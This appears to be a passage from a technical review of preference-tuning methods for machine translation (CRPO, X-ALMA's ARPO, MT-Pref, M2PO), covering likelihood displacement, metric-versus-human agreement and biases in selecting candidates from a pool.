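The choice of loss mattered little. With CPO instead of DPO, the COMET-22 score fell slightly to 86.07 after training on the CRPO pairs and rose slightly, from 85.81 to 85.87, after training on the triplet data. This makes sense because CRPO already selects only pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, which are the pairs CPO concentrates on.

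Outside translations were more useful when CRPO selected among them. Adding the triplet translations to the pool raised the COMET-22 score with CR× from 86.12 to 86.26, although training on the triplet pairs alone had done worse than CRPO. As in the first study, how candidates are paired seems to matter more than whether they come from another system.

### How the two selection rules compare

Both rules avoid the worst candidates. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues control the metric scores directly, by choosing how many places above and below the greedy translation to go in the ranking. CRPO controls them indirectly, because ALMA tends to give good translations higher probabilities, and a candidate with a higher probability than the best one is therefore rarely terrible.

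In the Cologne example, B is the most probable candidate and could well be the greedy translation. If it is, the first rule would choose A and reject C or D, depending on the step size. It would never reject B, because the rejected translation has to rank below the greedy one. CRPO can reject the greedy translation, and would reject B here if C were missing from the pool.

The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Finding good step sizes took nine training runs, whereas CR× has no constant to set and CR+ has one. Sampling already produces the probabilities that CRPO needs. However, CRPO keeps only one pair per sentence, which its developers acknowledge discards useful data. *M^2PO* (2025) trains on several pairs per sentence.

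No experiment has compared the two rules under the same conditions. The first study used ALMA-13B, CPO and greedy decoding, and the second used ALMA-7B, DPO with an SFT term and beam search. Cui and colleagues report no BLEU or chrF scores and no human evaluation, so their results do not show whether CRPO avoids the lexical losses seen with CPO.

CRPO carries an additional risk when the metric is wrong, because it selects pairs that the metric and the model rank differently, and in some of them the model's ranking will be right. Suppose a metric misses a mistranslated name and gives that translation the top score, while the model prefers the translation with the correct name. CRPO would favour this pair, and training on it would push the model towards the mistake. Requiring a large score difference offers some protection, but the team did not measure how many of the selected pairs were in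 the wrong order. Pairs drawn from one model can also share most of their wording, so that training against the rejected translation damages the chosen one too, a problem known as over-rejection.

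## X-ALMA: when the rejected translation is almost the same

X-ALMA, a successor to ALMA-R, covers 50 languages instead of six. Its last training stage addresses over-rejection, which Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) attribute to pairs whose two translations share most of their words. They changed the CPO loss so that it pushes less hard against the rejected translation in such pairs. They also stopped using metrics to rank the pairs, so X-ALMA can be compared with ALMA-R as a model trained on data that no metric influenced.

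X-ALMA builds on ALMA's 13-billion-parameter base. Xu and colleagues divided the languages into eight groups and gave each group its own module of low-rank weights, about 15% of the size of the base model. Each sentence passes through the base model and only the module for its language group. They trained the model first on ordinary text, then on large amounts of translated text, and then with SFT on about 4,000 carefully translated sentences per direction. For the hardest group (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Finnish, Estonian and Georgian), these stages raised the average COMET-22 score for translation out of English from 64.5 to 90.1. Preference tuning added another half point.

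### Pairs without a metric

Xu and colleagues built the pairs from the same sentences they used for SFT, which came from FLORES-200, older WMT test sets and NTREX, a collection of translated news. The model translated each source sentence, and they always used its output as the rejected translation and the reference as the chosen one. For languages with plenty of training data, they added a second set of pairs by giving GPT-4o the source and the model's output, asking for a better version, and using that as the chosen translation.

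XCOMET could have ranked these translations, as it did for ALMA-R, but Xu and colleagues did not want to use the same metric to build the training pairs and to evaluate the model. As a result, some pairs are in the wrong order. For example, when a translator misread an English original, as with the Martelly sentence, the pair for translation into English teaches the model to avoid a correct translation of the text it received.

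The GPT-4o revisions were supposed to reduce this noise, but Xu and colleagues don't describe checking that each revision was an improvement. They prompted GPT-4o for a refined translation every time, even when the first translation had no faults.

Always using the human translation as the preferred one had already worked poorly for ALMA, probably because the model learned to distinguish preferred from rejected translations by their source, human or model. X-ALMA's pairs allow the same shortcut, since the rejected translation is always generated by the model itself.

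Xu and colleagues also found that in 80% of the translation pairs, the model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected translations differed by no more than 20. For answers to open-ended questions, paired in the same way, the corresponding figure was about 300. Part of this difference is probably due to length, since such answers can run to several paragraphs.

### How a chosen translation loses probability

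DPO raises the probability of the chosen translation as strongly as it lowers that of the rejected one, so the two effects cancel exactly over any words the translations share at the start. Any damage has to come from the first difference onwards. Xu and colleagues leave out the upward push when they explain that the loss lowers the probability of the entire rejected translation, and of the chosen one too because it contains most of the same tokens.

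*Unintentional Unalignment* gives a more precise condition for likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which the model's weights would have to move to make the chosen or the rejected translation more probable. A small DPO step moves the weights along g_w − g_l. The log-probability of the chosen translation then changes in proportion to

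$$\langle g_w,\, g_w - g_l \rangle = \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The chosen translation becomes less probable whenever ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is larger than ‖g_w‖².

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g_w = (1, 1) and g_l = (2, 1). The dot product is 3 and ‖g_w‖² is 2, so the condition holds. The step is (−1, 0), which lowers the chosen translation's log-probability by 1 and the rejected one's by 2. The margin grows and the loss falls, although both translations become less probable.

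Similarity alone is therefore not enough for displacement within a pair. Two identical gradients would cancel, and the condition can hold only if the rejected translation has the larger gradient. Improbable text tends to have larger gradients, but the rejected translation in X-ALMA's pairs is the model's own output, so it usually starts as the more probable of the two. Displacement becomes more likely later, once training has made the rejected translation improbable.

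Calculating these gradients for every pair would be expensive, so *Unintentional Unalignment* derives a cheaper score of the same form. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) replaces each gradient with H, the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of an answer:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The researchers tested the CHES score on general chat data. Training on pairs with high scores made the chosen answers less probable, and training on pairs with low scores made them more probable. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording differs, did not predict the effect. Training on two translations that differ in only a few words therefore won't necessarily make the chosen one less probable.

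The lost probability must go to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls the displacement benign if those answers are equally good and catastrophic if they are much worse. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

The main result is that DPO training intended to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training made one refusal less likely to favour another. Adding an SFT term prevented the fall. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better still.

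Over-rejection in translation may well be the same effect, but Xu and colleagues infer over-rejection from changes in the output's wording rather than from the probabilities of the chosen translations.

### The adaptive weight

Their remedy, adaptive-rejection preference optimisation (ARPO), multiplies the log-probability of the rejected translation by a weight τ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ARPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \tau\,\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

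With τ = 1, this is the CPO loss. The weight depends on z, the gap between the average log-probabilities per token of the two translations, where |y| is the number of tokens:

$$\tau = \min\left(e^{\eta z} - 1,\; 1\right), \qquad z = \left|\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right|$$

Xu and colleagues set η to 1.5 and β to 0.1. The table applies the formula to two invented pairs in which every translation has 12 tokens.

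| | log-probability, chosen | log-probability, rejected | Gap per token | Weight τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pair | −14 | −15.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Distant pair | −14 | −20 | 0.5 | 1 |

The weight is e^0.15 − 1, or about 0.16, for the close pair. For the distant pair, the formula gives 1.12, which the cap reduces to 1. The weight reaches the cap at a gap of about 0.46, and for pairs with larger gaps ARPO is identical to CPO.

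The effect on training is clearest in the gradient. With τ as a fixed number within each step, and m_τ for the expression inside σ, it is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ARPO}} = -\big(1 + \beta\,\sigma(-m_\tau)\big)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \tau\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

A small τ directly weakens the push against the rejected translation. In the close pair, it also lowers the margin from 0.12 under CPO to −1.15, which raises σ(−m_τ) from 0.47 to 0.76. ARPO therefore pushes the chosen translation up harder than CPO does, while still pushing the rejected one down less.

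The next table compares the pushes for the close pair, assuming that the SFT term is an average over the 12 tokens.

| | Push up on the chosen translation | Push down on the rejected translation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, first step | 0.050 | 0.050 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.130 | 0.047 | 2.8 |
| ARPO | 0.159 | 0.012 | 13 |

The ratio is also the threshold for displacement. Under DPO, the chosen translation loses probability when ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ exceeds ‖g_w‖². The inner product would have to exceed 2.8‖g_w‖² under CPO and 13‖g_w‖² under ARPO. This agrees with the general result in *Unintentional Unalignment* that an SFT term and a smaller weight on the rejected side both help raise the chosen answer's probability.

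ARPO's weakness is that z compares probabilities, not wording or meaning. Suppose the model gives the same probability to the "cancelled" and "delayed" versions of the Cologne sentence. The gap is then zero, so τ is also zero, and training never penalizes "delayed", even though it is a serious error that the model is likely to make. CRPO is designed to find pairs much like this one.

ARPO's weight applies to the rejected translation as a whole. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) points out that many translation faults are in a few tokens, while the rest of the sentence stays the same. When ARPO reduces the penalty on the correct words in a rejected translation, it also reduces the penalty on the wrong ones.

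### ARPO and the other losses

Xu and colleagues compared ARPO with DPO, CPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO on the hardest language group, using the FLORES-200 test set. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO adds a comparison of the two answers' odds to the SFT loss. The researchers also tried adding an SFT term to the three methods that lack one.

| | COMET-22, out of English | BLEU, out of English | COMET-22, into English | BLEU, into English |
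|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (before preference tuning) | 90.1 | 26.5 | 88.2 | 32.1 |
| DPO | 53.6 | 0.7 | 79.2 | 7.1 |
| DPO with SFT term | 90.2 | 23.5 | 87.5 | 27.8 |
| SimPO | 16.7 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| SimPO with SFT term | 89.7 | 23.3 | 87.1 | 26.6 |
| KTO | 89.8 | 22.1 | 87.1 | 26.4 |
| KTO with SFT term | 90.3 | 26.4 | 87.5 | 29.2 |
| ORPO | 85.8 | 23.0 | 81.8 | 22.7 |
| CPO | 90.2 | 22.2 | 87.8 | 26.5 |
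| ARPO | 90.6 | 27.8 | 88.7 | 32.2 |

Only ARPO improved on the SFT model in every column. Training on these pairs with CPO raised COMET-22 by 0.1 points for translation out of English but lowered it by 0.4 for translation into English, and BLEU fell by four to six points.

DPO and SimPO destroyed the model's ability to translate, and adding an SFT term restored most of it. DPO did far more damage here than in the ALMA-R experiment, where plain DPO with the same β of 0.1 lowered KIWI-XXL by 0.6 points for translation out of English. The similarity of the preferred and rejected translations cannot easily explain this difference, because pairs sampled from a single model had worked for BLOOMZ with plain DPO, though at a β of 0.7, and for ALMA with CPO.

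X-ALMA's data is distinctive because the model's own output is always the rejected translation. Training on each pair therefore pushes the model away from its own style, however good the particular translation is. This could produce the same symptoms as over-rejection, and ARPO would reduce them in either case because it weakens the push against the rejected translation. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by using equally similar pairs in which the model's output is sometimes the chosen translation.

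The table also doesn't include a model given further SFT on the chosen translations alone. Those translations included GPT-4o's revisions, which the SFT model had not been trained on. ARPO resembles plain SFT when τ is small, so some of its half-point gain may come from more SFT on better targets. In the ALMA-R experiment, this kind of SFT accounted for much of the improvement in translation into English.

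Across all eight groups, ARPO raised COMET-22 in each of the 98 translation directions and XCOMET-XL in 95 of them. This consistency is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gains are small, between 0.1 and 0.6 COMET-22 points per group. According to estimates reprinted in the ALMA-R paper, people would agree with the metric's ranking 80 to 85% of the time for a gain of 0.62 points.

### Worse translations or different wording?

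Whether over-rejection matters to readers depends on whether the fall in BLEU reflects worse translations. For plain DPO and SimPO it clearly does, because COMET scores collapsed too. In the terms of *Unintentional Unalignment*, the displacement was catastrophic.

CPO is harder to judge. Its BLEU score for translation from English fell by 4.3 points, while COMET-22 barely changed and XCOMET-XL fell from 80.3 to 79.9. This suggests that the displacement was mostly benign, towards other wordings of about the same quality. In a Hindi example from Dhaipule and colleagues, replacing a formal word with a conversational one improves the translation but lowers BLEU, because the human reference translation uses the formal word.

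Xu and colleagues largely agree. They show several Chinese sentences with English translations by CPO, ARPO and a person, and mark each word where the two models differ from the human version. CPO differed more often, though they judged most of its changes harmless. They argue that the real problem with over-rejection is the few harmful changes hidden among the rest. These few examples cannot show how common such errors are.

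In ALMA-R, machines had written most of the chosen translations, so a model could move away from human wording while still imitating its training examples. In X-ALMA, many of the chosen translations were human ones from the same collections as the test data, so a model that learned to imitate them should have gained BLEU. BLEU fell under CPO instead, which means that training moved the model away from the rejected translations more strongly than it moved it towards the chosen ones.

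Comparing X-ALMA with ALMA-R also suggests that good neural scores do not require such a loss. The table shows results for translation from English on the WMT 2023 test data.

| | German | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, ALMA-R | 84.0 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| COMET-22, X-ALMA | 84.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| XCOMET-XL, ALMA-R | 68.8 | 71.3 | 74.4 |
| XCOMET-XL, X-ALMA | 69.4 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
| BLEU, ALMA-R | 30.4 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
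| BLEU, X-ALMA | 39.4 | 47.9 | 31.5 |

X-ALMA matched ALMA-R on XCOMET-XL, even though a larger version of that metric had helped to rank ALMA-R's training pairs and no version had been used to rank X-ALMA's. X-ALMA's BLEU scores were also 9 to 16 points higher. The two models differ in more than their preference data, and X-ALMA's SFT on older WMT translations may have brought its style closer to that of WMT's translators. Its BLEU scores were already about this high before preference tuning, so ARPO raised the neural metric scores while keeping BLEU high.

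Xu and colleagues evaluated ARPO with COMET-22, XCOMET-XL and BLEU, but not with human raters. Keeping metrics out of the training data makes COMET-22 and XCOMET-XL more trustworthy here than KIWI-XXL and XCOMET were for ALMA-R. But the evidence that neural metrics agree with people comes from few languages, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. The agreement also weakens on texts unlike WMT's, such as FLORES. For a language like Georgian or Kyrgyz, half a point on COMET-22 may not correspond to any difference readers would notice.

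## How often a metric ranks two translations correctly

Most of the experiments so far used a metric to decide which of two translations was better. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) compared several metrics with professional linguists' judgments, then used one to build a set of preference pairs called MT-Pref. That metric ranked roughly two thirds of the pairs in the same order as the linguists did, and later tests of other metrics gave similar results. The harm from wrongly ordered pairs depends on whether the metric's errors are random or follow a pattern.

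### The linguists' ratings

The team took 200 sentences from each of WMT's 2023 English–German and Chinese–English test sets and translated them with Google Translate, GPT-4, ALMA-R and two sizes of TowerInstruct. One linguist per language pair read all five translations of a sentence together and scored each from 0 to 100. The linguists gave equal scores to about 10% of the pairs of German translations and 25% of the pairs of English ones.

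For German, the five systems averaged between 83 and 88, with no significant differences. For Chinese–English, Google Translate averaged about 80 and GPT-4 about 79, while ALMA-R came last with 66. These scores are better evidence on whether ALMA-R matches GPT-4 than Xu and colleagues' human evaluation, which did not include GPT-4. ALMA-R clearly didn't match it in Chinese–English, although the linguist marked as many as a quarter of the Chinese source sentences as faulty, which may have hurt the smaller models more.

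The next table compares the metrics' rankings with the linguists'. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so random ranking gives about 0. "Top choice" is how often the translation that the metric ranked first was also the linguist's favourite, or tied for it. The figures for random choice follow from how many translations the linguists rated best.

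| | Tau, English–German | Top choice, English–German | Tau, Chinese–English | Top choice, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 26% | 0 | 39% |
| KIWI-XXL | 0.198 | 43.9% | 0.279 | 46.6% |
| KIWI-XXL and XCOMET-XXL, averaged | 0.223 | 45.5% | 0.304 | 46.6% |
| XCOMET-XL and XCOMET-XXL, averaged | 0.270 | 47.0% | 0.336 | 48.7% |
| COMET with a reference translation | 0.234 | 50.5% | 0.169 | 47.1% |

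Agrawal and colleagues chose the average of the two XCOMET versions. If ties are ignored, its tau values imply that it ordered about 64% of the German pairs and 67% of the English pairs as the linguists did. For Chinese–English, its top choice was only ten percentage points better than a random pick. The combination of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET that ranked the ALMA-R pairs did slightly worse.

### Ranking systems is easier

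The same study shows why metrics can have a good reputation despite such figures. Averaged over all 200 sentences, COMET scores put nine of the ten pairs of systems in the linguists' order for both languages.

Averaging a metric's scores over many sentences cancels random errors, but a preference pair compares translations of only one sentence. Suppose one system is slightly better than another, and a metric scores its translation higher for only 55% of sentences. If the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed, the better system will have the higher average score over 200 sentences about 96% of the time.

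Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *XQ-MEval*, found the same contrast with artificial errors. They had GPT-4o insert up to five major errors into human translations, asked native speakers to check the results, and tested whether metrics ranked the translations by number of errors. With three languages, tau was between 0.80 and 0.90 for simulated systems but between 0.32 and 0.50 for single translations. A developer therefore can't infer much about how well a metric will label pairs from how well it ranks systems.

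### Training on MT-Pref

To build MT-Pref, the team collected web text published after July 2022 and translated it between English and nine other languages with up to six systems. It ranked the translations of each text with the two XCOMET versions and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, producing about 18,000 pairs. NLLB-54B, an older translation model that was not in the linguists' test, supplied 46% of the rejected translations. The translations in many of these pairs probably differ more in quality than those the linguists compared, so fewer pairs should be in the wrong order.

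The team then trained TowerInstruct-7B on the pairs. The table gives results for translation out of English on WMT's 2023 test data. The last column shows how often the model assigned a higher probability to the translation the linguists rated best than to the one they rated worst, across both of their language pairs.

| | COMET | XCOMET-XL | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | Agreement with linguists |
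|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.32 | 85.32 | 1.78 | 52.25 | 53.25% |
| SFT on chosen translations | 84.26 | 85.11 | 1.92 | 53.29 | 58.50% |
| DPO | 84.64 | 86.14 | 1.44 | 49.90 | 59.50% |
| DPO with SFT term | 84.99 | 86.37 | 1.58 | 52.42 | 58.25% |
| CPO | 85.05 | 86.43 | 1.59 | 52.95 | 59.50% |

CPO improved scores on all four metrics, including chrF, which had fallen in the ALMA experiments. COMET rose from 82.77 to 83.14 for translation into English. Training on metric-ranked pairs can therefore improve a model's scores on other metrics even if many of the pairs are ranked wrongly. Agrawal and colleagues did not have people rate the trained models' translations.

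Only the last column is based on human judgment, and there SFT did nearly as well as CPO. The column covers about 400 comparisons, so the one-point difference between the two methods is about four comparisons. Most of what the models learned about the linguists' preferences could have come from the chosen translations alone.

The team also recorded the model's probabilities during training and found that plain DPO lowered them for both the chosen and the rejected translations. Until then, this drop had been only a plausible explanation for DPO's failure on ALMA.

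Choosing the metric with the linguists' help made little difference. For translation out of English, COMET after CPO was 85.05 with the chosen metric and 84.86 when the same translations were ranked with the ALMA-R combination. Into English, it was practically unchanged. The choice of candidate translations mattered more. With 6,000 pairs from each dataset, MT-Pref and the ALMA-R data gave nearly equal COMET scores, but chrF was two points higher with MT-Pref.

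### WMT's tests in 2025 and 2026

WMT's 2025 evaluation task covered more languages and harder, longer texts. Lavie and colleagues report that YiSi-1, which uses a language model's internal vectors to compare a translation with a reference translation, had the highest accuracy on single segments, at 0.558. chrF followed with 0.554, and COMET-22 reached 0.539. General-purpose language models were less accurate on segments. GPT-4.1 reached 0.489 and Claude 4 reached 0.352, although GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems. The organisers suggest that the difficult texts, smaller number of segments and wider range of languages contributed to this result, but they call for further analysis.

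This accuracy measure also counts ties, so YiSi-1's 0.558 does not mean that it would get 44% of preference pairs wrong. A metric gets credit for a tie only if the human rater also gave both translations the same score. One of the organisers' control metrics uses only the source sentence, so it gives every translation of that sentence the same score. Its accuracy of 0.193 means that raters gave equal scores to about 19% of pairs. Of the remaining 81%, YiSi-1 ranked at most about 69% correctly (0.558 divided by 0.807), and CometKiwi, with an accuracy of 0.484, at most about 60%.

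Another control metric takes only the translation as input, not the source or a reference, so it cannot tell whether the translation is faithful. It still reached 0.494, slightly more than CometKiwi, a widely used QE metric. Much of CometKiwi's accuracy could therefore come from recognising fluent text, though this result doesn't prove that CometKiwi ignores the source.

Language models took the lead in 2026, according to the WMT results in *Hy-MT3*. That year's measure for single segments, from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025), correlates the difference between two translations' metric scores with the difference between their human scores. If these differences were normally distributed, a metric with correlation ρ would agree with the human scores on which translation is better in a share ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs. The last column applies this formula.

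| | Accuracy, 2025 | Correlation of differences, 2026 | Estimated share in the right order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 0.484 | 0.426 | 64% |
| XCOMET-XXL | – | 0.540 | 68% |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.601 | 71% |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.610 | 71% |
| Best of the language models named here | 0.489 (GPT-4.1) | 0.736 (Gemini 3.6 Flash) | 76% |

The two years' scores are not comparable, so the change may be due partly to better models and partly to the new measure. A language model that gives many translations the same round score loses accuracy under the 2025 rules but can still have a high correlation. WMT26 (2026) also planned to change the raters' procedure by showing them several translations side by side. Even so, a developer building pairs today has good reason to try a strong language model before CometKiwi or XCOMET.

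### Comparing two translations at once

All these metrics score each translation separately, and the developer compares the scores. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) instead trains a metric that reads the source sentence and both translations together and predicts the difference between their human scores. When the translations are swapped, the prediction should change sign but keep its size, and an extra term in the loss penalises deviations from this.

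PEAR ranked 68.0% of pairs correctly on WMT's 2024 data, or 68.9% with extra training data labelled by GPT-4.1-mini. The test excluded pairs that raters had scored equally, so the result directly estimates how many training pairs would be in the right order. MT-Ranker, an earlier metric that reads both translations but only predicts which is better, reached 65.8% with ten times as many parameters as PEAR.

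PEAR, which evaluates two translations together, was only slightly more accurate than a metric with the same training data and size that scored each one separately. Its accuracy with ties was 57.9%, compared with 57.2% for the other metric. In a broader comparison on the same test data, PEAR's best version reached 59.2%, compared with 55.7% for XCOMET without reference translations and 55.2% for KIWI-XXL.

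Such a metric takes a lot of computation for large candidate pools, because 64 candidates form 2,016 pairs. Proietti and colleagues found that comparing every candidate with one fixed translation worked about as well as comparing all pairs, even when the fixed translation was a poor machine translation. They used PEAR to evaluate systems and choose among a model's outputs, but did not train a translation model on its rankings.

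### Raters also make mistakes

A metric and a rater sometimes disagree because the rater is wrong. In a test reported in *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored three translations of each of 217 texts, and experts then revised the scores and averaged them. On average, an annotator agreed with the experts' ranking on only 54.7% of pairs, a figure that is probably so low because ties counted as errors. Tencent's own metric, which uses two language models as judges, agreed on 59.9% of pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators achieved.

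Suppose a metric and a rater disagree on a third of pairs, the rater is wrong on 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The metric is then wrong on about 22% of pairs rather than a third, because 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.78 is about 0.33. But metrics are trained on human ratings, so they may share some of the raters' mistakes, in which case the true error rate is higher than 22%.

### Unfamiliar subjects

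Neural metrics are trained on WMT translations, many of them news, so a developer who uses one to rank translations of contracts or chemistry papers is applying it to a different kind of text. Zouhar, Ding and Currey (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, found that metrics trained on human ratings lost much of their advantage on biomedical text.

Earlier comparisons across fields often used different raters or translation systems for each field, which made the cause of a drop in agreement hard to identify. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, kept both the same. They collected 18,800 annotations of translations by six systems in three language pairs, covering news and two technical fields. The metrics' agreement with people on single segments was similar in all fields, but a gap appeared when the team averaged several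 annotators' ratings to reduce noise. On chemical texts, the metrics' agreement with people was between 0.78 and 0.83, while agreement among the annotators was 0.96.

The annotators were evidently very consistent on chemistry, so inconsistency on their part is less likely to explain why the metrics disagreed with them. The same problem may affect MT-Pref, since the linguists' test used WMT texts and the pairs came from the web.

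### Random and systematic errors

A metric's errors are fixed for any given pair, but from the model's side they can still look random. Suppose the training data contain many similar pairs, a fraction e of them are in the wrong order, and the model cannot tell which. For a margin m in favour of the better translation, the average pairwise loss is

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(m) = 1 − e, so the loss is lowest at

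$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

With 20% wrong labels, the best margin is log 4, or about 1.39. For CPO, the table also converts the margin into the ratio between the two translations' probabilities, and for DPO, into the change in that ratio since the start of training.

| Share of wrong labels | Best margin | Probability ratio at β = 0.1 | Probability ratio at β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 | 6 trillion | 67 |
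| 20% | 1.39 | 1 million | 7.2 |
| 35% | 0.62 | 490 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Random errors therefore shrink the margin but do not reverse it as long as the metric is right more than half the time. At β = 0.1, even 35% wrong labels leave a large preference for the better translation. A short training run may never reach the best margin, so the speed of learning matters more there. At a margin of zero, right and wrong labels push with equal force in opposite directions, so with an error rate of e, the net push is 1 − 2e times what it would be with perfect labels. This is 60% for an error rate of 20%, and 30% for an error rate of 35%. A developer can make up for this by training on more pairs.

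The calculation covers only the pairwise loss, but CPO also has an SFT term, which trains the model on the worse translation whenever a label is wrong. Random errors alone cannot explain Yang's result with neighbouring pairs, 38.7% of which were in the wrong order. The formula predicts a small margin of 0.46 in favour of the better translation, yet BLEURT fell by two points. This may be partly because the chosen translations' probabilities fall under plain DPO.

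Systematic errors have a different effect. Suppose a metric is again wrong on 20% of pairs, but the errors are all the pairs in which one translation leaves out a clause. The model can recognise these pairs, and their labels always favour the translation with the omission. No opposing labels limit the margin, so the model learns to omit clauses as readily as it learns the correct preferences from the other 80%. The metric's overall accuracy is the same in both cases, and none of the agreement figures above distinguishes them.

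The ALMA-R pairs contain at least one such pattern. Agrawal and colleagues found that the chosen translations were longer on average than the rejected ones, and that TowerInstruct produced markedly longer translations after training on these pairs. They attribute this to GPT-4, which by their count wrote 45% of the chosen translations, and note that nobody knows whether readers prefer the features TowerInstruct picked up. The chosen translations in MT-Pref are spread more evenly across several systems, which makes it harder for a model to learn one system's habits.

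### Overrating the best of many

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate from a pool favors translations whose scores are too high. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the metric adds a normally distributed error to each score. The candidate with the highest score is then the one with the most favorable error. The table gives the average size of that error.

| Candidates in the pool | Average overrating of the top candidate, in standard deviations |
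|---|---|
| 3 (as for ALMA-R) | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 6 (the most in MT-Pref) | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 64 (as for CRPO) | 2.3 |

The lowest-scoring candidate is underrated by the same amount. In a pool of 50, the top and bottom scores would differ by about 4.5 standard deviations even if all the candidates were equally good. Requiring a minimum score difference, as Vajda and colleagues did for two candidates, gives much less protection in a large pool. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues choose a candidate a fixed number of places above the greedy translation, which can avoid the top score. The candidate ranked 42nd from the bottom of 50, for example, would be overrated by only about 0.9 standard deviations.

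Real candidates differ in quality, so choosing from a larger pool still gives a better translation on average. If quality and errors both follow normal distributions, a share ρ² of the top candidate's lead over the average score reflects higher quality, where ρ is the correlation between scores and quality within the pool. With the 2026 correlations as a rough guide, that share would be about 54% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 18% for CometKiwi. Inconsistent human ratings lower these correlations, so the true shares are probably higher.

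The rest of the lead comes from the metric's errors, which in practice include failures to detect faults in a translation. A translation that reads well but leaves something out can outscore a complete one with a small visible flaw, and the more candidates a model generates, the more likely they are to include such an incomplete translation.

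## M2PO: fluent translations that leave things out

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Reward* that QE metrics systematically overrate fluent translations that leave out or invent content. Their method, M2PO (multi-pair, multi-perspective preference optimisation), lowers the scores of unfaithful candidates before building preference pairs. They published the paper in October 2025 and revised it heavily in July 2026.

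### Testing metrics on real omissions

The evidence comes from *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), a collection of translations that a small model produced in 18 language directions. Professional translators marked omissions, where source content is missing, and hallucinations, where the translation contains something unrelated to the source. An omission is partial if at least three words are missing, and full if at most one or two words are translated.

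Wang and colleagues scored 1,759 of these translations with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. They also prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for a coverage score, a percentage meant to fall with every omission or hallucination.

| | Average, no omission | Average, partial | Average, full | Correlation with translators' labels | Correlation without partial omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | 64.3 | 36.1 | 9.4 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
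| XCOMET | 79.5 | 52.9 | 16.1 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Gemini coverage score | 81.0 | 60.5 | 8.7 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

On average, both metrics ranked the three groups correctly. Scores for individual translations are less reliable. XCOMET separated very bad translations from very good ones, but between about 30% and 70% coverage its scores varied so widely that a more complete translation did not reliably score higher.

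The last column makes the metrics look worse than they are. Almost any measure can tell the rest apart more easily once the middle group is removed, and Gemini's correlation rose too. HalOmi also counts missing words regardless of their importance. For example, a Spanish translation of "Most televisions are made in a way to please the general public" counts as a partial omission because it leaves out "in a way", but giving that translation a high score is not much of an error.

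In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested Google's MetricX more directly. They removed a sentence from longer translations, or the last 20 to 80% of the words from single sentences, and checked whether the metric scored the shortened version lower. The 2023 version did so in only 58% of cases, when guessing would give 50%. The main 2024 version reached 82% without training on such examples and 96% with it, so developers can fix much of the problem in the metric itself. Omissions in the middle of a sentence may be harder to detect, and Dale and colleagues warn that results for artificial errors may not carry over to natural ones.

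*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) found that metrics' rankings of whole systems generally follow accuracy of meaning more closely than fluency. But metrics seem to penalise a single missing or wrong element too little when the rest of the translation is right. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, describes the same pattern for mistranslated key words, which people penalised heavily and metrics did not.

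### How an omission becomes the chosen translation

Wang and colleagues give the example of a German disposal notice, "Bitte nur restentleerte Gebinde dem Recycling zuführen", which asks people to recycle only completely empty containers. GemmaX2, a 9-billion-parameter translation model, translated this as "Please submit emptied containers for recycling." GPT-4o-mini translated it as "Please only contribute emptied containers to recycling."

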